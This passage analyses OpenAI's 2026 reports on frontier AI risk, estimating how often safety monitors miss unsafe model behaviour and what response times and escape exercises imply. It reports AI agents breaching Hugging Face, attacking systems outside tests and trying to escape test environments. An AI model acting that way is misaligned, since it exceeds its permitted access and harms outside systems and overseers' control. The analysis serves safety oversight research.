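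OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, which should lower p, and monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools. It also assesses "monitorability", or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which is closely related to the miss rate.

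The 30-minute targets in OpenAI's technical report limit the reaction time in the bound, if staff meet them. In the report's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from the released version of Codex reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of the baseline. This would make p about a hundred times smaller for that kind of failure, but the value of p still depends on the baseline.

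OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, leaving ample time for a one-hour response. However, OpenAI expanded its monitoring because of this incident, so detecting it is not an independent test of the monitor. Even if it were, one detected failure would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 95%.

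Better estimates could come from exercises that OpenAI already runs, in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape from their test environments. By the rule of three, 300 independent escapes that all triggered an alarm would give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Attempts by copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, though, and future models may fail in other ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

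At the end of November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. In effect, developers would need evidence about the miss term before building a more capable model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI has found monitoring harder as models become more capable, so a miss rate measured on one model may be too low for the next.

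The proposed measures are perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other evaluations. Perplexity could help decide when a developer must produce a new safety case, but it doesn't measure how often a monitor fails. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such figures are hard to compare between companies.

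The proposal is also relevant to false alarms. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and A News reports that the company cites the competitive disadvantage of doing so as a reason for common standards. The more a developer loses by stopping, the higher its best threshold, so a company that fears losing ground to its rivals will wait for more evidence before it stops. If every developer had to stop under the same conditions, each could set a lower threshold.
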